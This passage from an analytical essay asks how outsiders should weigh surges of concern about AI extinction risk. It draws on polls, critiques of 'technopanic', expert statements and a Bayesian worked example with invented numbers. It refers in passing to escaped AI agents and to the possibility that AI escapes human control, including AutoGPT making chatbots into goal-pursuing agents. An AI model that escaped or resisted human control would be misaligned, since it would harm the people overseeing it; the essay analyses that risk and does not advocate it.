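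Quinnipiac did repeat one question, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 per cent expected more harm, little changed since March, even though the escaped agents, the July letter and Coxon's post all came in between. Fear of extinction could still have risen, because the question was about daily life. But Coxon's warning had not made loss of control the public's main worry about AI. In the same poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33 per cent about AI agents doing so by themselves.

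Many Americans also considered the motives of the people warning them. The Express Tribune reported that about half thought AI leaders who talk of human extinction believe what they say, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. People who ask why a company would call its own product deadly are doing more than simply copying the speaker, whichever answer they reach.

### The case that 2023 was a panic

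The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has made the most detailed case that the alarm of 2023 was a panic. In *2024* (Techdirt, 2024), she traced it to a small movement that had long expected the end of the world and had gained rich backers. She estimated that $1.6 billion came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. In her account, this money funded hundreds of organisations, which supplied journalists with frightening quotations and politicians with draft laws.

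Others placed the episode in a longer history. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, had argued a decade earlier that new technologies regularly set off "technopanics" because bad news sells and interest groups profit from fear. He also argued that people usually adapt. James Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, listed predictions of famine, overpopulation and other disasters that did not happen, and described AI warnings as a self-reinforcing cycle. Whittaker made the same point about how such fears spread in her remark about ghost stories.

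Companies may also have gained from the fear. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) points out that AI executives advertise future harm, whereas tobacco executives played down the harm their products did. He argues that this drew politicians' attention away from documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and notes that executives who called for a pause in 2023 did not pause. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that extinction headlines do not distract the public, but they did not test the effect on politicians, who are Kayser-Bril's main concern.

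These arguments explain well how a weak claim could have become famous, and they give outsiders good reason to discount some of the publicity. They do less to show that the claim is weak. Lewis's list leaves out warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos and the ozone layer, and no such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. Lewis also counts a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions as a failure, because Covid-19 killed 7 million. But that figure covers only officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused nearly 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, so the prediction was not far wrong.

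*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to critics who thought extinction was getting too much attention, adds that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Showing that people exaggerated the risk in 2023 therefore doesn't show that the risk is small enough to ignore. But the principle doesn't mean we should take every frightening story seriously, since anyone can invent a terrible disaster.

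### What the fall and the return do to that case

A panic should pass, and this one partly did. At the end of 2023, Weiss-Blatt wrote that the campaign might backfire in 2024. A year later, she concluded that the panic had peaked and fallen. She cited the veto of a California bill that would have made AI developers liable for certain harms, Europe's second thoughts about its AI law, and a new US administration that seemed less interested in warnings of doom.

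Polls partly support her view. American concern about extinction dipped in 2024 but stayed at more than three-quarters of its earlier level, and neither Pew's broader measure nor the growth of safety research fell similarly. Politicians' interest declined much more than the public's concern did.

Concern then rose again, and by June 2025, more than a year before Coxon resigned, it had regained most of what it had lost. By September 2026, according to YouGov, it was about at its 2023 level among conservatives and far above that level among liberals. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while President Trump kept dismissing it. So Weiss-Blatt's reading of the new administration was right about the president but not about his whole party.

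The return of concern counts against the prediction that the fear would fade as earlier technopanics had, but it doesn't show that the 2023 rise was a response to evidence. Suppose a panic had an 80 per cent chance of producing a clear drop by the end of 2024, and a response to evidence had a 40 per cent chance. The drop then favours panic by 2 to 1. Suppose also that after such a drop, concern had a 30 per cent chance of regaining its old level by 2026 if it had been a panic, and a 60 per cent chance if it had been a response to evidence. The return then favours a response to evidence by 2 to 1, and the two results cancel out. Other numbers would favour one explanation over the other, but not by much.

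Someone who thinks the 2023 rise was a panic can also call the 2026 rise a second panic, set off by a viral post and fed by anger about data centres. That may be correct, but if supporters of the theory count both a fall and a rise in concern as confirmation, neither can test it. They could make it testable by predicting now that concern will drop again by late 2027 even if AI keeps improving, and by agreeing that they were wrong if concern stays high after the coverage fades.

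The size of the audience doesn't show whether a warning is right. Lewis opens his essay with the saying that a foolish thing remains foolish even if 50 million people say it, and the same is true of a sensible thing. If Coxon's post would have spread just as far whether or not he was right, its 100 million views have a likelihood ratio of 1, and an outsider should give the warning the same weight as if a hundred people had read it.

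## Combine the tests: how far an outsider should update

The size of an audience is not evidence of danger, so an outsider deciding how worried to be has to rely on the other tests. To combine them, the outsider multiplies odds by likelihood ratios. The arithmetic is simple, but the result will be badly wrong if a ratio belongs to a different claim or if the outsider counts the same evidence twice.

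### Three claims that people run together

People who said in 2023 that AI was dangerous could have meant that it would soon be very capable, that it could escape human control, or that extinction was a serious risk. Suppose Maya, who doesn't work in AI, thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI will outdo people at almost everything within twenty years. If it does, she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will escape control, and if it escapes, a 25 per cent chance that people will die out or never regain control. Multiplying these figures gives an extinction-level risk of 2 per cent.

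When GPT-4 comes out, Maya raises the first figure from 40 to 70 per cent, which raises her extinction-level risk to 3.5 per cent. Even if she became certain that very capable AI was coming, that risk would be only 5 per cent. To go higher, she would need evidence about control, or about what happens once people lose it, and much less of that appeared in 2023.

| Evidence from 2023 | AI will be very capable soon | AI could escape control | Extinction is a serious risk |
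|---|---|---|---|
| What ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do | Strong | Weak | Only by way of the other two claims |
| A chatbot's disturbing conversation with a columnist | Almost none | Some, since its makers had not intended it | Very weak |
| Hinton's and Bengio's explanations | Some | Arguments that others can check | Weak |
| Signatures on the pause letter | Some | Weak | Very weak |
| Signatures on the extinction statement | Weak | Weak | Some |
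| Amount of press coverage | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

In his essay, Bengio cites one of the better pieces of evidence about control, a program called AutoGPT that easily turned a chatbot into an agent pursuing goals on the internet. AutoGPT weakened the hope that people would use such systems only to answer questions, though it didn't show that an agent would resist being switched off.

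### A worked example

Suppose Maya has not looked at GPT-4 and knows only that concern rose sharply and that 350 people signed the extinction statement. She needs a claim that can turn out true or false, so she chooses "AI will cause an extinction-level catastrophe unless people change course." She starts by giving it a probability of 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49. The ratios below are invented.

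Maya thinks a sharp rise in concern had a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The second figure is high because such an impressive product would probably have alarmed people anyway. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, which raises her probability that the claim is true from 2 to about 2.6 per cent.

Maya then considers the signatures. Suppose each expert had an 11 per cent chance of signing if the claim is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false, a ratio of 1.1. If she treats the 350 signatures as independent, she multiplies her odds by 1.1³⁵⁰, which is more than 10¹⁴, and becomes surer of catastrophe than of almost anything else. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the signatures count as about ten independent judgements, so she multiplies her odds by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and ends at a probability of about 6.6 per cent.

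The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Result with a lower value | Result with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 2% | 0.7% (starting at 0.2%) | 28% (starting at 10%) |
| Ratio for the rise in concern | 1.33 | 5.0% (ratio of 1) | 9.6% (ratio of 2) |
| Effective number of judgements | 10 | 3.5% (3 judgements) | 98% (78 judgements) |
| Ratio for each judgement | 1.1 | 2.9% (ratio of 1.01) | 61% (ratio of 1.5) |

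The rise in concern makes the least difference to Maya's final estimate. Her starting probability matters a good deal, but its effect is easy to predict because someone who starts with a tenth of her odds ends with a tenth of her final odds. The effective number of judgements matters most because the likelihood ratio of each judgement is raised to that power, so changes in the ratio compound too. The effective number is 3 if the correlation between judgements is about 0.3 and 78 if it is about 0.01, and nobody has measured which is nearer the truth. If the organisers could have found 350 supporters whether or not the danger was real, each signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and Maya stays at 2.6 per cent.

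The arithmetic is therefore useful for finding out what a reaction assumes, though it is a poor way to estimate the risk of extinction. Going from 2 to 50 per cent on the same evidence would be justified only if the signatories were worth about 38 independent judgements of that strength, rather than ten.

Maya's 6.6 per cent is also too high. The signatures were part of the rise in concern, so she has partly counted them twice. If she leaves out the ratio for the rise, she ends at 5.0 per cent. She has also ignored everyone who considered the warning and rejected it, who are easy to overlook because nobody had organised a list of them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that a novice should weigh both camps by how reliable and how independent their members are, so a smaller camp can outweigh a larger one. If the sceptics amount to four independent judgements of equal strength in the other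 direction, they cancel four of Maya's ten, and she ends at 3.5 per cent.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose instead that Maya studied GPT-4's exam results and went from 2 to 3.5 per cent, as before. She then learns who signed the extinction statement, and many of the signatories had also been reacting to GPT-4. If she multiplies her new odds by the full 2.6, she reaches 8.6 per cent, but she has counted the exam results twice, once directly and once through other people who had read them.

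Her own reading multiplied her odds by about 1.8. If the signatories took full account of the same results, their factor of 2.6 includes the 1.8 she has already counted. Dividing 2.6 by 1.8 leaves about 1.5, which raises her probability to 5.0 per cent. She would have reached the same figure by relying on the signatories alone, so her own study of GPT-4 adds nothing to theirs unless she noticed something they missed.

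The remaining 1.5 represents what the experts know beyond the published results. This includes Bengio's years of work on machine reasoning and anything an engineer saw in an unreleased model. A columnist who spent an evening using the same chatbot as Maya has little to add.

Well-informed readers can make this mistake most easily because they follow both the research and the researchers' views. In 2023, such a reader could see GPT-4's exam results, then read the Metaculus forecasts, AI Impacts' survey and Bengio's essay, all influenced by GPT-4, and think they had four separate reasons to expect powerful AI soon. Someone who has looked at none of the technical evidence can give the experts' views full weight.

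### Whether knowledge explains the agreement

An outsider who can't estimate a correlation can still ask what produced an agreement. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that a consensus is good evidence when shared knowledge best explains it. This is likely if the experts share standards of evidence, if varied lines of evidence seem to agree, and if the people who agree are socially diverse. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

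In 2023, two views became more common or more visible among machine-learning researchers: that very capable AI would arrive much sooner than they had thought, and that the risk of extinction from AI deserved serious attention. Researchers still had no consensus that AI would cause extinction.

Researchers largely shared standards for judging AI's capability, but not for judging the risk of extinction. They used the same capability tests, even if they disagreed about what a bar exam measures in a machine. On extinction, even people who agree on the odds may disagree about how to respond. Bengio recalls that the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard differed in this way in 1939 over a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi, who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that one was possible, believed the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard believed it was to assume the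 worst and take precautions. Similarly, two AI researchers who both put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may disagree about whether to sign a warning. A participant in the forum discussion *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that many machine-learning researchers don't count extinction among the possible outcomes at all, because of the kind of evidence they demand.

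Loose wording can hide such differences. Miller cites the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where people with very different views could accept one document because it left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. The extinction statement called for "a global priority" without defining one. In Miller's treatment of quantum mechanics, physicists disagree about what the theory means but use the same mathematics, so their consensus covers only the part they share. By the same reasoning, the signatories agreed on little more than that the risk deserves attention.

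The second condition is that different kinds of evidence agree, since a pattern that appears in all of them is unlikely to be a fault in one. Evidence of capability in 2023 came from exams, programming, conversation and the scaling laws, but nearly all of it concerned large language models, so these lines of evidence were less independent than they looked. Miller also requires that nobody suppress contrary evidence, and critics were free to publish it, as Mitchell did with the puzzles that GPT-4 failed. The case for loss of control rested on arguments and a few chatbots that behaved oddly, and the case for extinction rested on arguments alone.

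Miller adds social diversity because a shared interest can make evidence seem to converge. In his example, several kinds of study all find passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies supported every one. The 2023 signatories included academics and the heads of rival companies, so no single employer can explain the list. But most worked on computing, many had read the same few books, and company heads may have liked the suggestion that their products were powerful. Others had an interest in dismissing the danger, including LeCun, who did so while working for Meta.

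People with different interests can make the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, according to Miller, scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. A prominent researcher had seemed to refute the theory that bacteria caused them, and accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory that would replace long-term antacids with one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to show that they were responsible. Similarly, in 2023 an executive who wanted attention and an academic who wanted a grant could have endorsed the same warning for unrelated reasons.

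Experts sometimes agree publicly on more than their knowledge supports. Miller describes a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe levels of radiation. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. AI researchers, by contrast, argued openly about extinction in 2023.

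Shared knowledge is therefore a good explanation of why researchers came to expect very capable AI sooner. It is a much weaker explanation of their concern about extinction, because they lacked both common standards and varied evidence on that question. An outsider therefore has less reason to defer to them on extinction, though the worried researchers may still be right.

### Why a social explanation is not a refutation

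AI could still be dangerous even if a historian proved that everyone who became worried in 2023 had caught the worry from a friend. To conclude otherwise would be to commit the *genetic fallacy*, which *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan, 2019) describes as the mistake of supposing that a belief's origin generally determines whether it is true. Srinivasan's oldest example is the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that horses, if they could paint, would paint gods that looked like horses. The remark makes the Greeks' belief in human-looking gods seem like vanity, but the belief could still have been true.

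Klement (2002) argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that a social explanation of a belief can defeat one argument for it, that so many people believe it because it is true. But the explanation does not by itself give a reason to think the belief false. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right half the time, so learning that a belief came from the toy is no evidence against it. Only a method that is usually wrong would provide such evidence.

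If Maya had proof that the rise was pure contagion, her ratios for the rise and for the signatures would fall to 1, and she would go back to 2 per cent. She should go below 2 per cent only if harmless technologies were more likely than dangerous ones to set off such a contagion.

The origin of a belief hardly matters when there is strong independent evidence for it. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany introduced one, but people would have found out that smoking is harmful even if the Nazi party had never existed. Kuran and Sunstein list campaigns against smoking among their examples of availability cascades, so a cascade can spread a true warning. The comparison with AI is limited, because people can check a warning about cigarettes against the health of millions of smokers, and no such record exists for machines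 more capable than people.

Explaining away an opponent's belief can also become circular. Srinivasan imagines a critic who says that her feminist views come merely from her education. She replies that they come from reflecting on women's experiences. Deciding which description is right is hard without first deciding whether the views are sound. Similarly, a critic might say that a researcher fears AI because she works in Berkeley, and she might answer that she followed an argument. To settle the matter, an outsider has to examine the argument.

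People don't apply such explanations evenly either. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* found that participants were more sceptical of scientific explanations of their own beliefs when the explanations involved abnormal functioning, but less sceptical of such explanations for beliefs they opposed.

### Calm can spread too

The lack of concern before 2023 may also have been herding. *Diary of a Doomer* is a memoir by a researcher who went to the University of Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. The researcher expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, were looking forward to machines replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. Most of them hadn't thought about it. According to the memoir's second part, AI researchers often dismissed *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about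 AI risk, as "philosophy".

The memoir alone is weak evidence, because its author already took the danger seriously and was recalling events from years before. But Bengio, a leading professor at the same university, has a similar memory. He recalls accepting the reasons for unconcern that were common among his colleagues and never considering that some knowledge might be dangerous.

Latané and Darley's smoke experiment shows how this can happen without anyone trying to reassure the others. Besides the students who sat with actors, they tested eight groups of three ordinary students. Five of the groups neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tried to look calm while glancing at the others, who were doing the same. Grace disagrees with him about fire alarms but accepts that embarrassment probably makes people understate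 their fears, and advises them to correct for it.

Some of the calm was reasonable. Bengio also writes that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them, and a researcher could have reached that conclusion independently.

Herding among the unworried affects Maya's starting figure. Suppose the arguments alone had led her to 5 per cent, and she had lowered this to 2 per cent because nearly all the experts seemed untroubled. If most of them had never considered the question, their calm was weak evidence and she should have started closer to 5 per cent. Starting from 5 per cent, the evidence in the worked example raises her estimate to 15 per cent instead of 6.6. She shouldn't ignore their calm completely, because some experts had thought about the danger and rejected it.

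### A checklist for the next surge

Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023, so more are likely. The table lists the most common mistakes in judging such events.

| Mistake | Sign of it | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Treating attention as belief | Someone cites views, articles or searches as proof of what people think | Find a survey that repeated the same question before and after |
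| Treating an old warning as new evidence | Nobody can name a recent observation behind it | Use a likelihood ratio close to 1 |
| Jumping from ability to extinction | The evidence is a test score and the conclusion is a catastrophe | Revise the forecast of capability, then look for evidence about control |
| Counting names | The number of signatories is the main argument | Ask how many judged separately, and how many declined to sign |
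| Using evidence twice | The experts cite results that the reader has already weighed | Add only what the experts know beyond those results |
| Rejecting a belief because it spread socially | The critic discusses friends and funders but never the argument | Return to the earlier estimate, not below it |
| Trusting calm without checking it | "Most experts aren't worried", with no reasons given | Ask whether they have studied the question |
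| Treating silence as reassurance | Coverage has faded, but no new result explains why | Keep the estimate until new evidence arrives |
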